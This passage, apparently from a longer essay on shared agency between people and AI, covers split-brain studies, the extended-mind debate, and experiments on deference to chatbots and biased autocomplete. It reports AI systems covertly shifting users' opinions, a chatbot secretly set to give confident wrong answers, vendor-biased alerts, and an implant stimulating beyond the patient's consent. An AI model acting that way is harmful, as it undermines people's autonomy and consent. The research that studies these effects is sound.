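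Her testimony is still useful on some points. She knows better than anyone what she was trying to achieve, and she can say whether she stands by the diagnosis after rereading the record. Her claim that she would have reached it without the software deserves much less weight, and so does her recollection a month later of who first thought of heart failure. A rerun with the relevant entry removed should count for more than the assistant's explanation, because it tests whether that entry affected the output.

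A short note written before the software's ranking appeared would be stronger evidence than either account. If the physician had typed "clot?" at that point, the hospital would know that she had abandoned the correct diagnosis because of the software, even if she later gave a sincere explanation of why heart failure had seemed more likely.

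## One agent, two agents or a joint agent

The methods so far for working out who made the physician's diagnosis all treat her and the software as separate candidates. But if a person and a system are coupled closely enough, it might be more accurate to count them as one agent, even if only the person has a body and a medical license. It would then be a mistake to ask which of them made the diagnosis, because they would have made it jointly.

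Researchers can study that question directly in split-brain patients by looking for signs that one agent has become two. The patients' two hemispheres worked together for years before a surgeon cut the main connection between them.

### What stays united in a split brain

Some split-brain results look very much like two agents. De Haan and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which researchers flashed a number on the left of a screen, so that only the right hemisphere of a patient known as Joe received it directly. Joe couldn't say the number, so he guessed aloud. After each guess, his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the number was higher or lower, until he said the right one. It looked as if one half of his brain was coaching the other. But de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the number all along and had trouble saying it, in which case the game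 helped him find the word.

Yair Pinto and colleagues reported results that fit a single agent better in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the method. Dots, shapes and pictures appeared to the left or right of center while an eye tracker checked that the patient was looking straight ahead. Two patients had to detect, locate, match or name them, answering with the left hand, the right hand or in words. The patients could respond to stimuli anywhere, and they were about equally accurate whichever way they answered. They never showed the pattern expected on the classic account, in which the left hand does well with things on the left, and the right hand and speech do well with things on the right.

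Perception was still divided. Split-brain patients generally cannot tell whether two shapes are the same if one appears on each side of their view. In the 2017 study, a patient matched pictures to each other better on the left and pictures to words better on the right. It made no difference whether he answered with a hand or aloud, so information from either side could guide either hand or the voice.

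Patients may not notice the division. In one of the 2023 experiments, patient DDC compared two shapes and rated his confidence. With both shapes on the same side, he did better than chance and was highly confident on 21% of trials. With one on each side, he did no better than chance but was highly confident on 52% of trials, and he said this version was much easier. A person can evidently feel that their mind works as a unit when part of it doesn't. The physician's feeling that she and the software think as one, or that she thinks alone, would therefore be weak evidence that she is right.

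### Three explanations for the remaining unity

Researchers have proposed three explanations, and more than one could be true.

The surgery leaves deeper connections between the hemispheres intact, so information may cross below the cortex, the brain's outer layer. For instance, the superior colliculus in the midbrain receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* discusses brain scans of a patient who had undergone the surgery four decades earlier. Activity in the visual areas of the two hemispheres was still coordinated, which suggests a route below the cortex.

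Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, especially the upper arm, so a patient who points with the left hand may be using the left hemisphere. Pinto and colleagues dismiss this explanation because pointing takes fine hand control, and they see very little evidence that a hemisphere has such control on its own side. The 2020 review treats the matter as unsettled. Either way, arm control cannot explain how patients gave correct spoken answers about things on the left.

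The third explanation is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere triggers a small movement of the eyes or face that the other can detect and use as a signal. The patients had many years to learn this, perhaps without knowing it. Pinto and colleagues reply that patients had no reason to learn it, because in daily life they move their eyes, which lets both hemispheres receive the whole scene. They add that such a cue could probably carry no more than one bit, the answer to a yes/no question, and that most of their tasks required more information.

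Another of their experiments doesn't meet that standard. A circle or a square flashed on one side of the screen. After a pause, a question mark or an "X" flashed on either side. DDC had to answer "X" if he saw an "X", and name the earlier shape if he saw a question mark. When the two symbols appeared on opposite sides, he was right on 81% of trials, and on 69% of those with a question mark. Pinto and colleagues conclude that deliberate, conscious thinking remains unified after the surgery, although the automatic merging of the two sides is lost.

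But one bit of information reaching the left hemisphere would have been enough. DDC answered aloud, which normally requires the left hemisphere. If the shape was on the left and the question mark on the right, that hemisphere was missing only whether the shape was a circle or a square. If the positions were reversed, it was missing only whether the symbol was a question mark or an "X". Pinto and colleagues think a patient would notice using such a strategy, and none has mentioned one. I don't find that very reassuring, because DDC didn't notice he was guessing in the other experiment.

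*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) presents a more direct challenge. It reports tests of three people whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely, all of whom showed the classic division. When a researcher touched a finger of one patient, TJ, she could show the spot with the thumb of the same hand on all 26 trials, but could show the matching spot on her other hand on only 4 of 30, no better than chance. When she had an object in her left hand, she repeatedly said she felt nothing there.

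Bekir and colleagues suggest that cross-cueing explains the 2017 results. Two of them, Michael Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz, had originally proposed that explanation. Some of the group's tests had only three or four trials and could easily have missed a weak ability, but TJ's result of 4 out of 30 is hard to dismiss. The two groups tested different people with mostly different tasks, and split-brain patients vary widely, so both sets of results may be correct.

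### Counting minds and counting persons

Even if researchers agreed on how information crosses between the hemispheres, they would not know how many agents a split brain contains, because two agents can communicate constantly and still be two. According to the 2020 review, a split brain may contain two agents, each with its own experiences, who coordinate what the body does. Or it may contain one agent whose experience is poorly integrated, as when someone watches a film with the sound out of step with the picture.

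The review concludes that there is too little evidence to decide. This conclusion carries some weight because the authors include both Pinto and Steven Hillyard, who had co-written a paper on cross-cueing. Theories of consciousness don't settle the question either. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system integrates, implies that a split brain has two conscious agents. Recurrent processing theory doesn't require such integration, so under it a split brain could still have only one.

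De Haan and colleagues propose an experiment that bears more closely on who decides. A patient would freely pick one of four options and indicate the choice by imagining something specific, while a scanner reads each hemisphere separately. With four equally attractive options, two independent choosers would agree only about a quarter of the time. Hemispheres that agreed no more often than that would be strong evidence of two deciders. Frequent agreement would be weaker evidence of a single decider, because hemispheres with the same past may well have the same preferences.

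The answer might also lie between one and two. Some philosophers have suggested that a split brain contains a fractional number of agents, such as one and a half. Others think it may contain two agents who share some, but not all, experiences and decisions.

Elizabeth Schechter, a philosopher who also co-wrote the review, argues in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018) that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. On her view, each hemisphere supports a mind with its own experiences and intentions. But being a person depends on self-consciousness, the ability to think of oneself as oneself, and neither mind thinks of itself as separate from the other. When either mind thinks about "me", it is thinking about the whole human being.

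The 2020 review reports a finding that fits this well, that each hemisphere of a split-brain patient could recognize a photograph of the patient's face as the patient's own. But recognizing a face falls well short of having a concept of oneself, and the right hemisphere usually can't speak, so it is hard to test what self-consciousness it supports.

Schechter distinguishes the number of places where decisions form from the number of persons who make them. If she is right, evidence that the physician's software forms its own judgments would not show that the software is a second person. It also would not show that the physician and the software are one person, because neither of Schechter's reasons for counting a split-brain patient as one person (shared self-consciousness and the lack of any sense of being separate) applies to them.

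### A centimeter of fibers

A surgical complication gave researchers an unexpected chance to study how much connection the two halves of a brain need to work as one. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a surgeon who intended to cut a patient's entire corpus callosum but had to stop when a nearby artery became dangerously congested. About a centimeter of fibers remained at the back, in a part called the splenium.

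*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) reports scans of this man and other patients who had had the surgery. Patients with a complete cut had lost much of the usual coordination between the hemispheres. Coordination remained widespread in those with some fibers left, including the man with only a centimeter.

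His behavior was just as surprising. Bekir and colleagues, who call him BT, expected only visual information to cross between the hemispheres, because the splenium mainly connects visual areas. But when they touched a finger on one of his hands, he indicated the matching finger on the other hand in all 10 trials. He also named four of five objects he held in his left hand, and with either hand he copied colored-block patterns without a mistake.

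The corpus callosum has around 250 million fibers, so unity evidently doesn't decline in proportion to the number a surgeon cuts. Unity may change little until the amount of connection falls below some minimum, then be lost suddenly. It may also depend on which fibers remain, because those at the back could provide a better alternative route than the same number at the front. Fernandez reports signs that in BT's brain, signals from the front took an unusual route toward the back, where they may have crossed to the other hemisphere.

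Earlier patients with only the splenium left had mixed results. Bekir and colleagues note that some who showed a division were tested within months of surgery, and that another may have had fewer fibers left than BT. They add that people born without a corpus callosum often show none of the usual signs of disconnection. So the brain may need a usable route and enough time to adapt to it, rather than a particular number of fibers.

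For devices, this is a reason not to judge integration by how much data passes between person and machine. The physician and her assistant exchange only text and clicks, far less data than an implant can record, but over a year that could be enough for each to reshape how the other works. By contrast, an implant with thousands of electrodes may do no more than move a cursor.

One patient can refute a general claim, such as that a centimeter of fibers is never enough, but can't show how often it is enough or why. BT was tested about six years after his surgery, and the three patients with complete cuts were tested 6 to 34 months after theirs, so he had at least twice as long to adapt, although patients in older studies remained divided for many years. Nobody tested BT soon after his operation, so he may never have been divided. The bedside tests may also have missed problems with functions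 that rely on the front of the brain.

Michael Miller, who worked on both studies, told Fernandez that the result could be direct evidence about what a unified conscious experience requires. The tests measured only whether information reached both hemispheres, so his claim goes beyond them. Two agents who shared all their information could pass the same tests, but this is also true of two agents in an ordinary, uncut brain, a possibility hardly anyone takes seriously. If we accept complete sharing of information as sufficient evidence of one agent in everyone else, we should probably accept it in BT.

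### Patient X

When a patient has a brain implant, whether anyone has wronged her can depend on how many agents there are. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) imagine a woman with depression, patient X, who agrees to have a closed-loop stimulator implanted. Her doctors explain that the software will learn from her brain activity and adjust the stimulation. The stimulation is meant to influence her serotonin system, as her antidepressants did.

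After several months, the software detects the start of a depressive episode and switches to a new pattern. It stimulates dopamine reward circuits, giving X a drug-like euphoria. The episode never develops, but she becomes impulsive and less able to control herself. She had agreed to an adaptive device, but arguably not to this. Tesink and colleagues compare the device to a surgeon who has a patient's consent to remove an ovarian cyst but also performs an extra procedure.

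Tesink and colleagues ask whether the stimulator has infringed X's rights over her own mind, such as a right to mental integrity. People usually hold such rights only against other agents who can follow moral rules. Lightning that triggers a seizure interferes with someone's mind but violates no right. The argument therefore works only if the stimulator is a moral agent in some sense. Tesink and colleagues assume that it is, using an account that requires only that a system act autonomously, interact with its surroundings and adapt, and that its actions have moral consequences. They acknowledge that many philosophers require more, such as consciousness. Their conditions are easy to meet, and a thermostat that learned its owner's habits might meet most of them.

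The answer then depends on how the device's agency is related to X's.

| Relation | What happens when X becomes euphoric | Does the device infringe her rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate agents | The device acts on her, as another person might | Yes, if her consent did not cover it |
| One agent | Part of her own agency affects another part, as when an unwanted memory comes to mind | No, because the device is not someone else |
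| Hybrid agency | She and the device sometimes act separately and sometimes as one | Only if they were acting separately |

Tesink and colleagues do not choose between these relations. They find hybrid agency especially hard to apply because it is unclear when a person and a device are acting together. When two people carry a sofa, each knows what the other intends. But X has no idea what the stimulator is about to do, and even her doctors can't easily find out. So it seems wrong to say that X and the device produced the euphoria together, and anyone who accepts hybrid agency should probably count this episode as one in which the two acted separately.

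More troublingly, counting X and the device as one agent would remove her protection against the device when she most needs it. Tesink and colleagues think this view is most tempting when a device is involved in so many of a person's mental states that nobody can separate its contribution from hers. But then a stimulator that altered X's mood once would infringe her rights, while one that controlled her moods all day could not, because it and X would be the same agent. Heavy involvement is therefore a poor reason to stop treating the device as separate.

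One could avoid the problem by denying that the stimulator is an agent and directing X's complaint at the people who designed or implanted it. Tesink and colleagues answer that the designer and the doctor had too little control over this change. They also doubt that software could always wait for a doctor's approval, since a seizure or an acute episode may need an immediate response. However, a designer could prevent the software from ever stimulating the reward circuits, which would require no waiting. A designer who didn't do this arguably infringed X's rights, whichever theory of the device's agency is correct.

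Tesink and colleagues set responsibility aside. In their view, establishing that someone or something has infringed X's rights doesn't establish who is to blame or who should compensate her. But that finding can be a reason to stop the stimulation at once, and it can affect later judgments about other people. If the device is a separate agent that wrongs X, a doctor who knowingly leaves it running may be complicit in that wrong. If X and the device are one agent, the doctor can't be complicit in a wrong by someone else, but might still be negligent.

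### Unconscious processes and wayward causes

One argument for counting the person and the device as a single agent is that people already share control with unconscious processes. For example, people reach for a cup without consciously working out which muscles to tense. The philosopher Walter Glannon, quoted by Tesink and colleagues, writes that sharing control with a device is "not fundamentally different" from sharing it with unconscious processes in a normal brain.

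This is persuasive for a device that helps someone do what they were trying to do, such as a stimulator that steadies a hand. It is less persuasive for patient X, because not everything that happens in a person's brain is part of their agency. A seizure, for example, starts in the brain but isn't something the person does. The processes that guide a hand towards a cup are part of someone's agency because they serve the goal of getting the cup and adjust if that goal changes. The euphoria served no goal of X's, except perhaps avoiding depression, which she had agreed to pursue in a different way.

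One objection to the one-agent view comes from the theory of action. On the standard theory, an event is an action if the person's mental states, such as an intention, caused it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is there to exclude cases known as deviant causal chains. Suppose a man intends to shoot someone, and the intention makes him so nervous that his finger shakes and pulls the trigger. His intention caused the shot, but he didn't shoot on purpose. Similarly, if a state produced by a stimulator causes someone to act, it may be the wrong kind of cause for the act to count as the person's own. If so, the device could not be part of that person's agency.

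The objection works for a stimulator that makes an arm jerk. It is weaker against another of Tesink and colleagues' examples, in which stimulation leads a woman to form the intention to move her arm, and she then moves it in the usual way. Only the origin of her intention is strange, and people's intentions often come from things they don't choose, such as hunger or an advertisement. Excluding this case would require an account of which mental states are really hers.

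Tesink and colleagues accept that anyone who counts the person and the device as one agent may have to treat the device as part of the person's mind. They leave that dispute to others.

### Can a device be part of a mind?

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is the best-known argument that a mind can extend beyond the skull. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They think it would be arbitrary to refuse to call this a belief merely because the information is outside his head.

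Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to everything people look up. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts its contents. He also wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure this is necessary.

The physician's software assistant is always available at work and easy to consult. Whether it meets the trust condition depends on her. If she accepts its top diagnosis automatically, the software is a better candidate for being part of her mind than if she checks the diagnosis against the record. A careless physician would then have a stronger claim than a careful one that the diagnosis came from her own (extended) mind. Requiring that she had accepted the information beforehand would avoid this result, because she had never considered the ranking until the software produced it. Clark and Chalmers were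 least sure of this condition, but it seems to be the most important one for an assistant that generates new suggestions.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of it. In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), they point out that the metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the temperature of the room. The strip and the room constantly affect each other, but the strip's expansion doesn't extend into the room. Similarly, a notebook may affect Otto's thinking and be affected by it without doing any thinking itself.

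Clark replies that the notebook must also play the same role as a memory, since connection alone was never supposed to be enough. Adams and Aizawa doubt that it does, partly because marks on paper get their meaning from people, whereas thoughts have meaning without anyone interpreting them. If a language model replaces the notebook, it is harder to say which side this point favors, because philosophers disagree about whether the model's internal states mean anything apart from how people interpret them.

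The objection does at least show that we can't infer a single agent from close coupling alone. Even constant mutual influence doesn't by itself make the physician and her software one agent, any more than it makes a married couple one agent.

### Could she have formed the same judgment alone?

Baum and Laux offer a more modest test, which concerns a person's judgment rather than the boundaries of the mind. If the person could, in principle, have formed a judgment with the same content by independent means, the person and the system are complementary, as when a judge considers a risk score alongside the facts of a case. If not, they form what Baum and Laux call hybrid intelligence. They describe a surgeon whose augmented-reality display marks the boundaries between tissues and the areas of risk. Without the display, the surgeon couldn't perceive those boundaries and so couldn't make the same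 judgments about them.

Hybrid judgment can also develop slowly. A clinician who has spent years with an intensive-care warning system may come to judge danger by the patterns the system detects. Even when she overrides an alert, she does so partly by the system's criteria. Baum and Laux regard this as a problem for oversight, because someone who is supposed to catch a system's errors needs a way of judging that is independent of it.

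The test is useful, but its result depends heavily on the words "in principle". The physician could have diagnosed heart failure by reading the whole record, so in principle her judgment is complementary. In practice, she couldn't have read several hundred entries with a patient waiting. A hospital concerned about independent checks should care more about what she can do in the time she has. She writes a short note before the ranking appears, so the hospital could estimate this by checking how often her notes contain the diagnosis she later signs.

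The test may also count too many systems as hybrid. A doctor needs a microscope to judge that a sample contains bacteria, but the microscope seems only to supply information. Baum and Laux try to exclude such cases by adding that a hybrid system must change how people perceive or reason, as well as what data they have. This condition is sensible, but it differs from the test's requirement that people couldn't reach the same content without the system, and Baum and Laux accept that it can be met to different degrees.

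The test also does not establish whose idea something was. Bradford Smith's idea of a bouquet of carrots came from a chatbot, but by this test his advice was complementary because he could have thought of it without the software. Baum and Laux explicitly avoid claiming that a person and a system with hybrid intelligence act as a joint agent. A surgeon who depends on a display for every judgment in an operation can still be the only agent trying to remove the tumor.

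### Where the split-brain comparison fails

A split-brain patient's hemispheres can disagree. Soon after the surgery, some patients have an "alien hand" that moves outside their conscious control. But the hemispheres still share a body, so an injury to the patient harms both. They also share a past, including the years when they worked as one brain, and nearly everything the patient wants benefits both equally. These shared interests are probably a large part of why split-brain patients seem ordinary in daily life, and why Schechter's claim that two minds can make up one person is believable.

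A physician and her software share very little of this. The software loses nothing if she misses a blood clot. Its vendor can replace it overnight with a version trained on different data, while she can't replace her habits that way. Above all, its behavior may serve the interests of the company that made it. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion, a supplier of health-record software, would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The company had taken payments from an opioid maker in return for alerts designed to increase opioid prescriptions. A ranked list of diagnoses or treatments could have the same kind of bias and be harder to recognize as advertising.

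Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognition spaces* that when a human and an AI system are each capable on their own, they work well as a pair only as long as their goals overlap, and people have to maintain that overlap through feedback. Tighter coupling can help because corrections travel faster, but only while the human can still monitor and restrain the system. Once that control weakens, tighter coupling can amplify errors and dependence.

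Unlike the two hemispheres of a brain, a physician and a software vendor need a contract or an audit to keep their goals aligned. This is a practical reason to keep counting them as separate agents, however smoothly the software fits into her thinking. If the hospital treated her and the software as one agent, a change the vendor made to the ranking for its own profit would look like a change in her medical opinion.

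## How far people who consult AI still decide for themselves

If the physician and her software are separate agents, she could use it in different ways, from checking each suggestion against the record to repeating whatever it ranks first. Her own account of which she does is not very reliable. Psychologists test this more directly by deliberately making an AI assistant give wrong answers and counting how many people accept them.

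### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used this method in three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered seven short puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

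Some participants had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside the puzzle and could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, with a short explanation. It sounded confident either way. The first experiment compared 238 people who had the chatbot with 121 who did not.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 71.0% |
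| Chatbot set to be wrong | 31.5% |

A correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by about 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). Participants never opened the chat on nearly half of the puzzles, and these averages include those puzzles.

Participants with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Still, the answers they felt surer of were somewhat more likely to be correct. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persists even when the advice is wrong and people are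 rewarded for accuracy.

Accounts of the research say people followed wrong answers about 80% or about 73% of the time. The higher figure (79.8%) comes from the first experiment alone, and the lower (73.2%) pools all three. Both count only the puzzles on which a participant opened the chat and the chatbot was set to be wrong. In the pooled data, participants rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. In the first experiment, people followed the wrong answer on about 42% of all puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, including those where they didn't open the chat.

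### How many answers the chatbot changed

Even the lower figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was always the intuitive one. More than half of the answers people gave without help were also wrong, so many who repeated the chatbot's mistake would have answered wrongly anyway.

In the first experiment, the wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all puzzles, but participants consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect on the puzzles where participants didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by roughly 27 points (14.3 / 0.528) on those where they did. The same calculation for the correct chatbot gives a gain of roughly 46 points (25.2 / 0.544).

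| Per 100 answers after consulting the chatbot | Chatbot wrong | Chatbot right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed it | 80 | 93 |
| Net change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right | 27 | 46 |

Random assignment makes this estimate possible. Because the puzzles that came with a wrong answer were chosen at random, they were no harder on average than the others, and the people solving them were no less able. But random assignment identifies only the average influence across many answers. If a participant consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer and then answered "10 cents", there is a roughly one in three chance (27 out of 80) that she would have got it right alone, but the data don't show whether she would have.

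The other two-thirds did not necessarily decide for themselves either. Someone who copies "10 cents" without reading the puzzle has taken the answer from the chatbot, even if she would have made the same mistake on her own. This is another case of preemption, like the example of Suzy's and Billy's rocks.

A different design can identify individual answers that an AI changed. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants first judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of trials where the AI disagreed with them, but on only 0.3% of trials where it agreed. Because people so rarely changed their answers when the AI agreed, its disagreement must explain nearly all the changes.

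The note the physician writes before seeing the ranking works in the same way. However, someone who has already committed to an answer may treat the AI's suggestion differently from someone who sees it at the start. When human and AI thinking are closely coupled, there is often no first answer to record.

### Time pressure, incentives and trust

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on puzzles without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on puzzles with it. Correct answers from the chatbot offset much of the time limit's effect. When the chatbot was right, rushed participants who used it regularly answered 71.3% of puzzles correctly, about twice as many as rushed participants who hardly used it.

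Rushed participants who opened the chat followed wrong advice about as often as the others did (72.3% and 74.6%). But in the pooled data, time pressure made people about 12 percentage points less likely to reject the chatbot's wrong answer and find the right one. They did so only 6.2% of the time when rushed.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps people judge the AI's advice. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% vs. 87.6%), so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Since the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

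This is encouraging, but a wrong chatbot still lowered accuracy at least as much for participants given incentives and feedback as for the others. Incentives and feedback raised unaided accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%, so these participants had more correct answers to lose. With a wrong chatbot available, they got 45.5% right, about 19 points below their unaided level, while the others lost about 12 points.

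People who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong advice. In the first experiment, a participant whose trust score was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice after opening the chat, compared with an average participant. A participant one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had about a quarter of the average participant's odds. The link with intelligence did not appear in the second experiment, but it did appear in the pooled data.

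These traits were not randomly assigned, so the results don't show that reducing someone's trust would protect them. Participants also filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot and thought it had helped.

### When deferring is a decision

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as a calculation, but stays in charge of the reasoning. They count following a wrong AI answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle correctly as offloading.

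This classification uses people's answers to infer how they thought. A participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would still count as surrendering. When the chatbot was right, careful and careless users mostly gave the same answer, so the classification can't be applied. The experiments are good evidence that people often adopt wrong answers, but weaker evidence that they stopped thinking.

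Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their first experiment illustrates this, since people with the chatbot answered about 51% of puzzles correctly, compared with 46% for those without it, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. Participants also didn't know about the hidden instructions, and anyone who had found ChatGPT reliable before had some reason to trust it. The advantage disappeared only for the motivated participants in the third experiment, who got 63.3% right with the chatbot and 64.2% without it.

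Whether it is sensible to defer to an AI is a separate question from whether the person decided to defer. Suppose a physician reads an audit showing that her diagnostic software is better than she is at spotting heart failure. She decides to accept its diagnosis unless the patient's symptoms clearly contradict it. This decision covers hundreds of later cases, even if she thinks about most of them only briefly. A colleague who signs identical notes, but accepts the suggestions because they are already on the screen, has made no such decision.

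The two would respond differently to evidence. If a new audit found that the software had become worse, the physician would change her policy, while her colleague might not notice. By this test, the participants in the third experiment who received incentives and feedback were deciding for themselves to some extent, because they rejected wrong advice more often and correct advice less often. When the chatbot was wrong, however, they still followed it more than half the time. People can pass this test only if they realize that they are deferring, and Shaw and Nave warn that users may not know when or why they have done so.

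### Opinions formed while writing

Researchers can't score opinions as right or wrong, so they have to detect an AI's influence by comparing what people believe with and without it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which 2,582 participants wrote short essays on political questions. As some of them typed, a deliberately biased AI suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab.

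In the first experiment, the AI's suggestions favored standardized testing in education. Writers who saw them ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without help. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, which suggests that reading them was enough, although these people may differ from other writers in ways that random assignment doesn't control for.

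The second experiment measured participants' opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task. Those who wrote with the biased AI moved toward its position, while those who wrote without it did not. Most participants who saw biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

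Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the reason. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall. In any of these cases, writers could not work out which of their thoughts to discount just from knowing that the tool is biased. The experiments measured only short-term effects, and they do not show whether the new opinion was any less the writer's own than the old one.

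People also let AI change how their opinions come across to others. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues. One of three AI models then wrote another version of each, based on the writer's paragraph, a list of their reasons or just a rating of how far they agreed. The writers had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own.

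Readers who did not know AI was involved rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such effects did not reliably change how often people edited the AI text or preferred it.

This study did not measure whether the writers' own opinions changed. Their choice may have been more deliberate than the editing rate suggests, because they had already written a paragraph to compare with the AI's, and about half of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better. When Röttger and colleagues selected AI paragraphs that stayed closer to the writer's position, the exaggeration fell by 55%, but writers also preferred the AI version less often (in 49% of cases, down from 59%), probably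 because these paragraphs seemed less clear and confident. Some writers may have knowingly accepted a little exaggeration for better prose, while others probably didn't notice it.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An AI writing assistant that argued for one side influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

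*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,291 of those writing sessions to find out how this happens. The researchers also had 19 new people write with a similar assistant, then showed each of them a replay of their session and asked what they had been thinking. Suggestions appeared when a writer paused for a second or two, often before they had finished forming an idea. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to stress the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

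In the logs, people wrote more about topics the AI had suggested, even when the analysis left out text they had accepted directly. Their own choice of topic could explain part of this link, since the AI based its suggestions on what they had already typed. But some writers admitted in interviews that a topic had not occurred to them before the AI suggested it.

These writers felt fully in control because they could reject or edit anything the AI suggested. They did have that power, but it protected them only from suggestions they disagreed with. One writer, who already thought social media was harmful, accepted the AI's reasons and then said she would probably have given a different one. Because she agreed with the AI's reasons, she saw no need to reject them, and she never wrote down the one she would have given herself.

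### Tracing influence through a conversation

People are poor at noticing an AI's influence and at remembering later which ideas came from it, so some researchers try to trace that influence from records of the conversation. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a system that traces the influence on goals. It treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements, which are the smallest conditions that someone could check separately. For example, the outcome might be an itinerary for a day in Manhattan, and one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch.

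CoTrace works in four steps:

1. A language model identifies the desired outcomes and breaks every message into single actions, such as proposing an idea or carrying out a request.
2. It extracts the requirements and records who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. It judges whether each earlier action led to a requirement directly, indirectly or not at all. A draft that prompts the user to ask for something new counts as indirect influence.
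4. It adds up the scores. A speaker's contribution to shaping requirement *r* is the sum of *I*(*a* → *r*), where *I* is the strength of influence and *a* ranges over the speaker's actions that proposed something.

In 638 real conversations with chatbots, the AI did 11% to 26% of the work of shaping goals, depending on the type of task, but nearly all the work of carrying them out. It rarely set the overall direction, but it contributed about 33% of individual requirements in writing tasks and 47% in data analysis. When a simulated user gave deliberately vague instructions, the AI's share of requirements rose from 31% to 70%. So people who leave the details open may hand over many small decisions without meaning to.

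Ten people then used CoTrace to examine their conversations about planning a trip. Nine said it revealed something they had not noticed, and their average rating of how much of the work they had carried out fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions," one said. Kim and colleagues note that the scores shown on the screen may have influenced these ratings.

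A low AI share doesn't mean that the AI's contribution was unimportant. If CoTrace analyzed the physician's work, it would credit her with the goal of finding out why her patient is short of breath. The AI's "treat for heart failure first" might be only one requirement out of twenty, but it is the one that harms the patient. CoTrace also can't establish whether a user would have asked for the same things without the AI. Its judgments agreed with those of human checkers more than 90% of the time, but the checkers were reading the same conversations and couldn't know this either.

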